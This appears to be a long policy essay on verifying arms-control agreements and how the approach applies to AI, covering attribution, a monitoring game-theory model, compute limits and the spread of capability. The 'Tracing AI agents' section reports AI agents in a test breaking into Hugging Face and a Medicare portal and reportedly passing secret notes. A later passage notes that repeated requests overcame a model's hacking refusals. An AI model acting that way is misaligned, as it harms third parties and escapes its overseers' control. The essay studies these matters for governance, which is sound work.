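A cyber operation can take longer to notice than to attribute. In March 2020 SolarWinds, an American company, began sending customers an update to its network software that contained a hidden way in for hackers. About 18,000 customers installed it. The security firm FireEye exposed the operation about nine months later, after the hackers had broken into FireEye itself. Within weeks, American agencies said the hackers were probably Russian. In April 2021 the White House named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, as responsible, which Russia denied.

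So the victims took nine months to notice, and a government took four more to formally accuse Russia. It was much less clear that Russia had broken an agreed rule. The hackers had used their access to spy, which no arms control treaty forbids and which the United States also does. They could have used the same access for sabotage, and in the first weeks a victim could not have been sure which to expect.

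### Who chose the target?

Drone strikes are easy to see, and observers can often tell whose drone it was. But they can't see whether a person or the onboard computer picked the target, which they would need to know to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human input. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that the same aircraft can attack either way and that only the control software, which outsiders can't see, differs. Altmann writes that early models of such weapons may have been used in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023. People saw the fighting in both countries but still could not say whether it included an autonomous attack, and this uncertainty makes a ban difficult to enforce.

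Altmann thinks that inspecting the weapons beforehand would help only a little, because armed forces would regard an inspection of their software as far too intrusive and could load a different version soon afterwards. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful. He suggests that inspectors look only at critical parts, such as the one that fires the weapon, and check what can send commands to them. If a command can come from software they cannot inspect, they assume that AI could be in control. This makes the inspection narrower and easier to accept, but it still needs a way to prevent later changes, and Mittelsteadt says his methods for this require more research.

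Altmann and his colleague Mark Gubrud proposed another approach in 2013, which is to check after the attack. A treaty would require a responsible human to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and each side would keep records to prove it:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands, from just before the choice of target until just after the order to fire. The weapon keeps its own record of each shot and its time. Both records stay with the state that owns the weapon.
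2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. Immediately after the attack the station sends its code and time stamp to the weapon, which stores them. This is meant to prove that the two were in contact at the time.
4. An international organisation collects the codes, either during inspections or over a secure channel.
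5. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for some of them and computes the codes again. If the codes match, nobody has altered the records.

The organisation would choose some attacks at random and others because they looked suspicious, for example if a weapon reacted faster than a human could, or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could steer.

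A matching code shows that a record has not changed since the software computed the code, but not that the record was genuine. A state could film an operator at a console while the software chose the targets, or keep no record of an attack and hope that nobody asks about it. Altmann acknowledges that researchers have yet to study cheating systematically, and that weapons that destroy themselves in the attack need a different procedure, in which they send their data home first. The treaty will also have to define what counts as control, including whether it is enough that the record shows a tired operator taking one second to approve a target the software proposed.

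Altmann considers a lack of political will the main obstacle. More than 100 states have called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but ten oppose one, and the forum where these states meet decides by consensus.

The scheme is also slow by design. Mittelsteadt cites the American official Paul Nitze's standard that verification should catch any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. That is faster than the Syrian investigations, but it would be little help to a country that lost a war in the meantime.

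Rules on autonomous weapons govern their use, but they need recorders, codes and an inspectorate in place before the weapons are used. This weakens the claim that enforcing rules on use can wait until there is a breach.

### Tracing AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out long series of actions on their own to pursue a goal. When one breaks into a computer network, the victim may be able to work out what happened but not whose agent it was.

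An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The company disclosed it on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, from which the company worked out the course of the attack within hours. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model was running them or whether the attackers were using the model through a company's online service or running their own copy.

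OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the discovery to 20 July, but Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that the company realised this on 16 July, after Hugging Face published its disclosure. OpenAI's announcement credits its own security team with discovering the unusual activity, whereas Reuters' sources say that the company noticed it only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI.

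In another case, discovery took longer. An OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI did not learn of it until August.

OpenAI could trace its agents because they ran on its own systems and it had logs of their actions. A provider can use such logs to connect an action on someone else's network to a particular model and to the person or test that set it running, but only if somebody reads them. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who called analysing such logs "101 of agent monitoring" and wondered why the leading laboratories did not do it. When OpenAI went back through its agents' activity, it found that they had also got into a few accounts on other companies' services.

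The provider also decides who else can see the logs. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An outside government that wanted to check OpenAI's account would depend on OpenAI for most of the evidence.

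Anthropic, another AI developer, was in a similar position in 2025. That November, it reported that a group had used its Claude model to carry out most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The group was using Anthropic's service, so the company could watch the accounts and close them. Anthropic also judged that the Chinese state was behind the group. This was a much larger inference than linking the activity to accounts, and the company published little that would let outsiders check it.

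None of this works when attackers run a model on their own machines, as anyone can with models whose weights are public. The developer then has no logs, because the model sends it no data. Hugging Face relied on the same lack of logging for its defence when it analysed the attack with a publicly available model on its own computers, partly to keep the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Attackers could still make mistakes that gave them away, and their victims would still have logs, but investigators would again have to do the sort of work that followed SolarWinds.

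Even complete logs can leave doubt about whether an attack was intended. OpenAI says that its agents were fixated on solving the test, and there is no sign that anyone at the company told them to attack Hugging Face. The bombing of London in August 1940 was also an accident, and Britain retaliated because it couldn't know that. A rival government that found an American company's agent in one of its systems would have to decide whether someone had sent it, possibly weeks before the company knew that anything had happened.

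### What visibility buys

Lamberth and Scharre argue that states hold back from using a weapon either because they fear an adversary's retaliation or because they think using it is wrong. Visibility strengthens both restraints, but an adversary also needs to know who was responsible before it can retaliate. People can condemn a gas attack before they know who ordered it, and their condemnation helps maintain the norm for future cases. But they do have to recognise the forbidden act when they see it. A stigma against autonomous weapons would be hard to sustain because nobody can reliably identify an example.

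States may keep a weapon even when its effects are horrific. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet most of the world has renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to military value. They argue that nuclear weapons are uniquely effective politically, and that arms control works best on weapons that are not especially useful.

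States with nuclear weapons have kept them, but none has used one in war since August 1945. One explanation is that the prospect of retaliation deterred leaders. This fits the relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union well, but it is less convincing where the opponent had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan or Britain in the Falklands.

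The political scientist Nina Tannenwald explains such cases by a taboo. In her account, leaders came to see nuclear weapons as a separate category of weapon that a decent state does not use, and this ruled them out even when no one could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Sceptics reply that leaders also had practical reasons for restraint. Guerrillas in a jungle are poor targets for a nuclear weapon, North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, and any use would have set a precedent that could later hurt the user. There is also some evidence that the taboo is weaker among the public than Tannenwald's account might suggest. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, a majority of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city in a scenario where it spared American troops' lives.

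The 81 years without nuclear use since 1945 also do not prove that the risk was low. If each year had carried an independent 3.6 per cent chance of nuclear use, a run that long would still occur about one time in twenty.

Which explanation is right matters for the argument about development and use, because they lead to different predictions about a leader who could use a nuclear weapon anonymously. If leaders have held back mainly because of deterrence, their restraint depends on attribution, and an untraceable bomb would seriously threaten it. If they have held back mainly because of the taboo, many would refuse to use even an untraceable bomb. The history since 1945 doesn't settle the question, because no leader in that time could have counted on using a nuclear weapon in war without others finding out whose it was.

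## When monitoring can deter secret development

A government that has promised not to build a weapon may still do better by building it in secret. Whether it would depends on how likely the other side is to notice, how quickly the government could finish, how valuable the weapon would be, and what the government would lose if the agreement collapsed. Coe and Vaynman combine these factors in a model that can be used to calculate how much monitoring a ban would need.

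Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse to let rivals inspect them. Two rivals could save money by negotiating the outcome they would otherwise reach by arming against each other. The usual explanation for why they seldom do so is that each fears the other will cheat. But a state that intends to keep its promise should be able to remove that fear by allowing inspections.

### A ban without inspectors

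The model has two states, one that could develop a weapon and one that watches it. In each period they divide something they both want, worth one unit. The watching state first either proposes a division or takes a costly step, such as a war, sanctions or an arms build-up. If the other state accepts the proposal, it then decides privately whether to work on the weapon. If the work succeeds, the watching state learns of it at once, and the newly armed state can demand a larger share. If the work fails, the state can try again next period.

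Under a ban, the watching state offers a better division than it otherwise would, and withdraws the offer if it detects cheating. Suppose that it has no inspectors and must rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Coe and Vaynman prove that a ban can then hold if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is patience: how much one unit next period is worth now.
- λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon.
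- τ is the chance that the other side detects a period of work that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the ban saves the two states together, compared with the arms race or war they would otherwise have.
- k is the cost of one period of secret work.
- W is what the violator can expect once it has the weapon, and V is what it can expect if the other side catches it and the ban ends. W − V is therefore its gain from success over punishment.

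The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat. The violator spends k now for a chance λ of gaining W − V next period. The left side is what the violator risks losing. The watching state can offer at most S as a reward for good behaviour, because if it offered more it would be better off without a ban. If the violator's work succeeds, the weapon is public and the ban ends, so the violator keeps this reward only if the work fails and the watching state doesn't notice.

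If δ = 0.95, S = 1, k = 0.1 and W − V = 8, everything the two states will ever divide is worth 20 units today. The ban saves a twentieth of that total, and a successful violator gains two-fifths of it. When λ is 0.05, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 8 = 0.28. The left side is 0.0475 + 0.9025τ, so the ban holds if τ is at least about 0.26. If the violator can work twice as fast, so that λ is 0.10, τ must be at least about 0.66.

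| Case | λ | W − V | S | Detection needed per period (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow programme | 0.05 | 8 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Fast programme | 0.10 | 8 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Fast programme, weapon worth half as much | 0.10 | 4 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Fast programme, ban saves twice as much | 0.10 | 8 | 2 | 0.27 |

Halving the value of the weapon does more to deter secret development than halving the speed of the programme. This is one reason to prefer a limit over a complete ban in some cases. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra warheads matter less to a state that already has a hundred.

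The table holds the payoffs fixed, but in the full model a faster programme can also change what each side would get without a ban. With these payoffs, if λ rises above about 0.14, even certain detection does not deter a violation. The violator gets one whole period of work before anyone can respond, and a chance of the weapon above about 14 per cent is worth more to it than the reward it would lose. Coe and Vaynman avoid this by assuming short periods, so that little can happen in any one of them. In practice, the length of a period depends on how fast the other side can detect a violation and act. If a government takes a year to respond, the period is a year long, however good its satellites are.

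### Catching it in time

Monitors need to detect a secret programme before it succeeds. If a programme has a 5 per cent chance of success in each period (λ = 0.05) and a 26 per cent chance of being detected (τ = 0.26), a state that kept trying until it either succeeded or got caught would get caught first about 83 per cent of the time. At λ = 0.10 and τ = 0.66, the figure is 86 per cent. Monitors therefore need a much higher chance of detection in each period to achieve similar overall odds against the faster programme.

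Monitors are less likely to discover a short secret programme than a long one if their monthly chance of discovery is the same. Suppose that chance is 5 per cent. They would have a 71 per cent chance of discovering a 24-month programme (1 − 0.95²⁴), but only a 26 per cent chance of discovering a six-month one. To raise the chance for the six-month programme to 71 per cent, they would need a monthly chance of about 18.5 per cent.

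Discovering a programme in its last week is of little use, so suppose also that the other side needs three months to respond to a violation. It now has to discover the longer programme within 21 months, which it does 66 per cent of the time, and the shorter one within three months, which it does only 14 per cent of the time. The delay slightly reduces its chance of catching the longer programme in time and almost halves its chance of catching the shorter one.

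These figures assume that each month brings an independent chance of discovery, which often overstates the odds of detection. Later inspections can fail for the same reason as the first, either because a good cover story still holds or because inspectors keep visiting the wrong place. More visits to the declared reactors at Tuwaitha, for example, would have done little to expose the magnets elsewhere on the site.

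### What else an inspector sees

If spies and satellites can't provide a high enough τ, the arming state can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except whether the state was complying, the two sides could always find a level of access that made a ban work, no matter how tempting the weapon was. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would be in the same position as a state that armed openly without any agreement, and both sides would save money in the meantime.

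But inspectors see other things. A visit to check that a base has no forbidden missiles also teaches the visitors how to attack the base. So an agreement with inspections has to meet a second condition, which keeps the watching state from exploiting what it has learned:

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A is what the watching state could expect from attacking once its inspectors have been inside. V is again what the arming state can expect if the ban collapses, in this case because it throws out the inspectors and starts work on the weapon. The left side combines these two payoffs, and the right side is the total available to the two states. If the left side is larger, no division of the total can satisfy both.

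In the same slow case, suppose the arming state can expect 8 units if the ban collapses and 16 if it gets the weapon. Suppose also that A, what the watching state can expect from a conflict, is 11 before any inspections. The agreement fails once A rises above about 11.7. Inspections that raised A by three-quarters of a unit would therefore make the agreement fail, even though the ban saves a full unit.

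Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter one state from arming, but not so much that the other is tempted to exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements, and the two sides can't make a deal even though both would gain from one.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors are looking for and what is near it. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. The plants that make the material are few and hard to hide. To check for work on the weapon itself, inspectors might have to search many military bases for an activity that a government could pass off as testing ordinary explosives. They would need much more access to have the same chance of detection, and that access would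 be to places where the state keeps other secrets.

This matters for the argument about development and use, because both bans apply to development. Inspectors don't have to observe every step in making a weapon if they can observe one that the maker can't avoid. Coe and Vaynman explain the nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States in the same way. It provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives, which critics saw as a gap. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran could not safely have accepted inspections at those bases, because the United States might have used them to choose targets.

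### Evidence from past negotiations

The model predicts that states will make agreements without inspections where they can see enough from outside, agreements with inspections where the trade-off is mild, and no agreement where it is severe. Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods of rivalry and find examples of all three outcomes.

The limits on warships between the world wars needed no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of one soon from some source. Limits on armies and air forces would have been harder to monitor, because aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military planes and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. The Allies' supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown that intrusive inspection could work, and France wanted it for any general agreement. Britain refused because its stocks of war material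 had run dangerously low, and officials feared that if inspectors revealed this, France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

The same problem arose throughout the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA advised limiting inspections in any disarmament agreement to protect American secrets, even though it thought only inspections could ensure Soviet compliance. Coe and Vaynman also offer some evidence that the Soviet Union refused inspections for security reasons and not just out of habit or ideology. In 1959 it accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty, which put no inspectors on Soviet territory.

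In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected it, and American officials privately decided that inspections of their own factories would not be in their interest either. SALT I, signed in 1972, needed no inspections because satellites had improved. Satellites could count silos and submarines more reliably than missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. The case doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring, since the Soviet Union was behind in numbers in 1964 and had an obvious reason to reject a freeze. But the change from missiles to launchers suggests that monitoring influenced the terms.

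Negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF) came closer to a direct test, because the inspections changed while the weapons stayed the same. The missiles were carried on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellites. In the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections either.

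The second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, produced a much narrower scheme. Verification was difficult partly because the Soviet Union made a banned missile, the SS-20, in the same factory as the SS-25, which was legal and looked similar. The Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing details of the others. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes another method, in which inspectors distinguished the two by the neutrons they gave off. Both governments accepted the treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Political change in Moscow also made this easier, as Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals were resisting inspections partly to hide waste and incompetence.

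Iraq after the Gulf War illustrates a trade-off too severe for any agreement. The United States was demanding inspections while trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he lived in them. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. According to Coe and Vaynman, nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such places. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

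This explains Iraq's behaviour in the late 1990s better than in the first years after the 1991 Gulf War, when it was hiding a biological programme from inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also say that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That claim is harder to accept, because it assumes that Washington mainly wanted to end the weapons programmes and would have left Saddam in power once it knew they were gone.

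Coe and Vaynman chose these periods partly because they differ so much. The arms races in them account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes the trade-off important. But because Coe and Vaynman did not examine every failed negotiation, their study cannot show how often the trade-off was the main obstacle.

### Telling a weapon from ordinary technology

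In a broader study, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined two properties of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity, and *integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Vaynman and Volpe's work to AI.

They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

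- **Physical properties.** A warship has heavy armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a dangerous microbe may look like one that a vaccine laboratory would keep.
- **The path of development.** The plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb.
- **Patterns of deployment.** In the 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos, while civilian rockets took off from well-known launch sites above ground.
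- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn civilian equipment into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

In the model, poor distinguishability lowers τ, so a ban needs more intrusive monitoring. Integration makes that monitoring more dangerous, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon that uses a widely used technology may learn about many others or take home trade secrets. Cheap technologies with many applications tend to become integrated. Nuclear technology is expensive and usually kept separate from other technology, so a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

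Several technologies changed category over time, which gave Vaynman and Volpe 29 episodes to compare.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles from about 1970 | Limits that satellites could check |
| Low | Low | 6 | Producing nuclear material | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| High | High | 16 | Warships | Limits without inspections |
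| Low | High | 5 | Anti-satellite weapons | Three failed rounds of talks |

States can sometimes agree to inspections even when developing a weapon looks like ordinary civilian work, as they did with nuclear technology. American officials recognised in the 1950s and 1960s that the early stages of a bomb programme looked almost exactly like a peaceful one, but governments still accepted inspections. When West Germany discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States in 1967, it worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but it did not mention any risk to the rest of its armed forces. It also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

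Weapons in orbit became harder to distinguish from other spacecraft over time. In the 1960s, satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognise a Soviet weapon in orbit. By the late 1970s, satellites supported ordinary military forces and commercial services, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

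Vaynman and Volpe also explain the success of SALT differently. In 1962 American intelligence could already find the main Soviet launch sites, but the space programme used the same rockets and facilities as the missiles. By 1971 the two programmes had become physically different enough for analysts to tell them apart. Better satellites would have been much less useful without that change. The explanations are compatible, but if satellites were responsible, states can hope to fix a verification problem with better sensors, whereas if the change in the rockets was responsible, better sensors may not help with a technology whose peaceful and military versions remain the same.

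The evidence is stronger for some parts of the theory than for others. Only two episodes are in the group with the best prospects. Of the six with low distinguishability and low integration, half produced no agreement. Among the five with the worst prospects, the one major agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification, as the theory would predict. Vaynman and Volpe published their criteria and case studies, but they did the scoring themselves and had to weigh conflicting attributes. It may be hard to keep knowledge of how a negotiation ended from affecting the scores.

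### AI training and AI research

AI is not among the 24 technologies, which include only weapons and the platforms that carry them. But Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the group with the worst prospects, because its purpose would be hidden in its code, and inspectors who examined that code might learn about many other systems. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states would do better to regulate behaviour and observe its effects, although states could then respond only after damage has been done.

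That conclusion depends on inspectors having to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. But Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run that uses more than a certain amount of compute (the processing work needed to train a model). Inspectors would then have to establish how much computing took place, but not what the model was for.

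Large training runs are in some ways like building battleships. They use thousands of chips from a concentrated supply chain, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Daley considers training runs harder to recognise than missile silos but easier than biotechnology. Outsiders can see the building, but they can't see what the chips are doing. The same cluster may be training a new model, serving customers or working for an intelligence agency, and its operator can switch between these jobs far faster than a shipyard can change what it builds.

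So under a limit on compute, training looks moderately distinguishable and highly integrated. That makes it most like warships among the four groups, but monitoring it requires more cooperation from the data centre's owner, because a satellite photograph won't show the size of a training run.

Training also has to remain a step that developers can't avoid. Uranium or plutonium is essential to a nuclear weapon, whereas the amount of compute needed for a given AI capability can fall as methods improve. Daley mentions this and adds that a model can gain abilities without a new training run, by using more compute while answering a question. A compute threshold that covers every dangerous system this year might miss some later.

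AI research looks less promising on both properties. A researcher testing a new training method may need only part of a cluster, and will use the same code and equipment as one testing a harmless method. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to understand the experiment, which means reading the work that a laboratory most wants to keep from its competitors and that a government may want to keep from its rivals. Monitoring research would therefore have to be more intrusive than monitoring training, and would expose more sensitive information.

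### Separating the signal from the secret

Inspectors can ease the trade-off by collecting less information. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that the inspected state needs what she calls demonstrable control over information. The inspector's equipment must be unable to collect more than the agreement allows, and the inspected state must be able to confirm this. Engineers working on nuclear disarmament have developed two approaches. An information barrier takes a sensitive measurement but passes on only a limited result. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that two warheads are the same without revealing what either is like.

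Proving that a device collects nothing else can also be awkward for the inspectors. They may have to show the other side how it works, which could teach that side how to fool it, or could reveal technology that the inspectors' own intelligence services use.

Daley's 2026 proposal for AI extends the idea from single devices to the whole verification system. The system must have what he calls *filterability*, which means that evidence that a training run obeyed the rule can be separated from other information about the data centre, and that the inspected side can check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. In his example, laboratories and cloud companies would produce tamper-evident records of chip use. A jointly run technical body would compare a narrow set of these records with chip inventories, and could ask for access if they didn't match.

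Before anyone relied on such a system, the technical body would have to specify what each channel could reveal and then try to extract more from it. It would also have to test the channels together and over time, because reports that are harmless individually may be revealing in combination. A series of reports containing only the words "below the limit" might show how often a laboratory runs large experiments. Gaps in the records might show how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst could combine these with electricity use, job advertisements and satellite images, and could store the data until better AI could analyse it.

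Daley thinks better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach, because an inspected state that fears what clever analysis could reveal will hand over less data. The other side will then be less certain about compliance and ask for more access, which makes the first state more nervous. Filterability is meant to slow this cycle, though Daley does not claim it would end it. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown the approach would work against a determined government.

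Opinions differ on how close workable monitoring is. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya sketches a monitor that rival states could add to existing data centres, and asks specialists to point out mistakes. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative say they are cautiously optimistic about verifying AI, but they doubt that tools made for industry will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

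States could also have a third party do the monitoring and report only whether each side is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both sides have to trust the third party to report violations and keep everything else secret. After what happened to the UN inspection teams in Iraq, a government might reasonably doubt that the other information would stay secret.

### What the models leave out

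Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know everything relevant except whether the arming state is secretly working on the weapon. Their own account of Iraq contradicts this, because American officials did not understand how much inspections threatened Saddam and so misread his refusals. A model that included this kind of misunderstanding might predict conflict even where an acceptable level of inspection existed.

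They also assume that a successful violation becomes public immediately, because a newly armed state will want to use its weapon as leverage. But Israel has preferred to stay ambiguous about its nuclear weapons, and a government or company with a secret AI system might also prefer silence. It could use the system to improve its cyber operations or its next model without announcing it. The violator would then keep receiving the agreement's rewards after it had succeeded, so the watching state would need a higher τ than the inequality implies.

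The model also omits false alarms, so an innocent state never appears guilty. Coe and Vaynman say only that a modest rate of false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain without changing the main results. But if the chance of a false alarm is 2 per cent each month, an innocent state has a 38 per cent chance of triggering at least one in two years. If every alarm ended the agreement, few agreements would last. Inspectors therefore need a way to investigate an alarm before anyone responds, and this uses up part of the warning time.

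The inequality gives an exact value for τ, but governments have no agreed way to estimate it. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by detonating it in a very large cavity, and during the debates over a test ban nobody knew exactly how practical this was. Opponents of a ban assumed it was easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Physics alone could not settle the question, just as it could not settle the number of inspections in 1963. A compute threshold would invite the same dispute over how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect.

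Some evidence suggests that governments don't set monitoring mainly by how dangerous a weapon is. AMC Insights (2026) looked for closer verification of riskier weapons and found this pattern only in part. This finding is compatible with the trade-off, since the most dangerous weapons may also be the ones states are least willing to show inspectors. For AI, AMC Insights recommends starting with less intrusive measures.

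Finally, the model requires both sides to gain from restraint (S > 0 in the inequality). Daley warns that this may not be true of AI if the leading country expects a lasting advantage from staying ahead, because it would then have little reason to give its rival any warning. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* calls the lack of political will a bigger obstacle than verification. It notes that the United States and Russia never opened their whole nuclear arsenals to each other, but agreed after decades of negotiation on which parts to show. It suggests that countries could likewise submit only their riskiest AI models for testing.

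The recent history of nuclear arms control supports the point about political will. Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces and regularly exchanged data. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later (Albertson, 2026, *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*), even though the missiles had not become any harder to count.

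The United States and China have so far avoided the question of monitoring AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither includes verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), and neither limits what the two countries may build.

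## How AI capability spreads

A limit on large training runs works only while a dangerous capability requires a large training run. The first developer of a capability usually needs one, but others can often get the same capability with much less computing power. They can copy the finished model, train another model to imitate it, or learn how its makers built it.

### Copying a model

A model's weights are stored in a file, which Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts at about one terabyte for the leading open models. A file that size takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. Training such a model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. Someone who steals the weights can therefore skip training, the stage of development that outsiders have the best chance of detecting.

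Inspectors can discover a theft of plutonium because some is missing from the store. Someone who steals a model's weights takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the only trace may be a large transfer in the developer's network logs. Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Even a developer that wants to destroy its own model would struggle to prove it had, because training normally saves many copies across many chips. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He argues that governments should prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model because containing it later may be impossible.

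Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight, and the rest closed. Releases are the easiest channel to observe because they are public and dated, but nobody can track where the copies go. The developer also loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, which are often easy to remove. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused. Repeating the request a few times was enough to overcome these refusals, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

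People can also copy a closed model's abilities without having its weights. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes distillation, in which someone sends questions to the model through its online service, saves the answers and trains a smaller model on them. This can take as little as a few thousand questions and tens of dollars, though copying all of a leading model's abilities would surely cost far more.

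A single question sent to help copy a model looks like any other customer's, but a provider may notice a pattern across many. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites Anthropic's report of large campaigns that used multiple accounts to copy its models' reasoning, coding and tool use. A provider can close the accounts but can't take back the answers. Some companies now show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. This also makes the model less useful, because the detailed outputs that help users also make a model easier to copy, as *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out.

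### Learning how to build one

Published methods are available to everyone at once, although readers still need chips, engineers and perhaps months of work to apply them. A publication is easy to see, but it is hard to tell whether another laboratory is using the method, and nobody can withdraw an idea once others have read it. Barnett is particularly worried about methods for distributed training, which splits one training run among several sites. Leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish these methods, which could eventually let a developer use many small clusters that no one monitors.

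Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Their new employer can use it as soon as they start work. Employers and governments can often see where people go but can't make them forget what they know.

Secrecy slows the spread of capability through these channels but doesn't stop it. Hatz describes how the physicist Leo Szilárd tried, with limited success at best, to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

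Rivals can also make the same discovery independently, and knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look. In that case, there is no transfer between laboratories to detect or reverse.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell how a developer acquired a capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but did not publish its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable scores, and published its weights and a description of how it was trained. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek may have relied on this kind of distillation, its own discoveries or both. Once it published R1, other developers no longer needed to distill OpenAI's models or discover a method themselves.

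### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough measure of how fast capability spreads through all these channels combined. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and measured the time back to the most recent date when no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient because an open model can count as caught up with a slightly lower score. Requiring a strictly higher score would lengthen the lag to six months.

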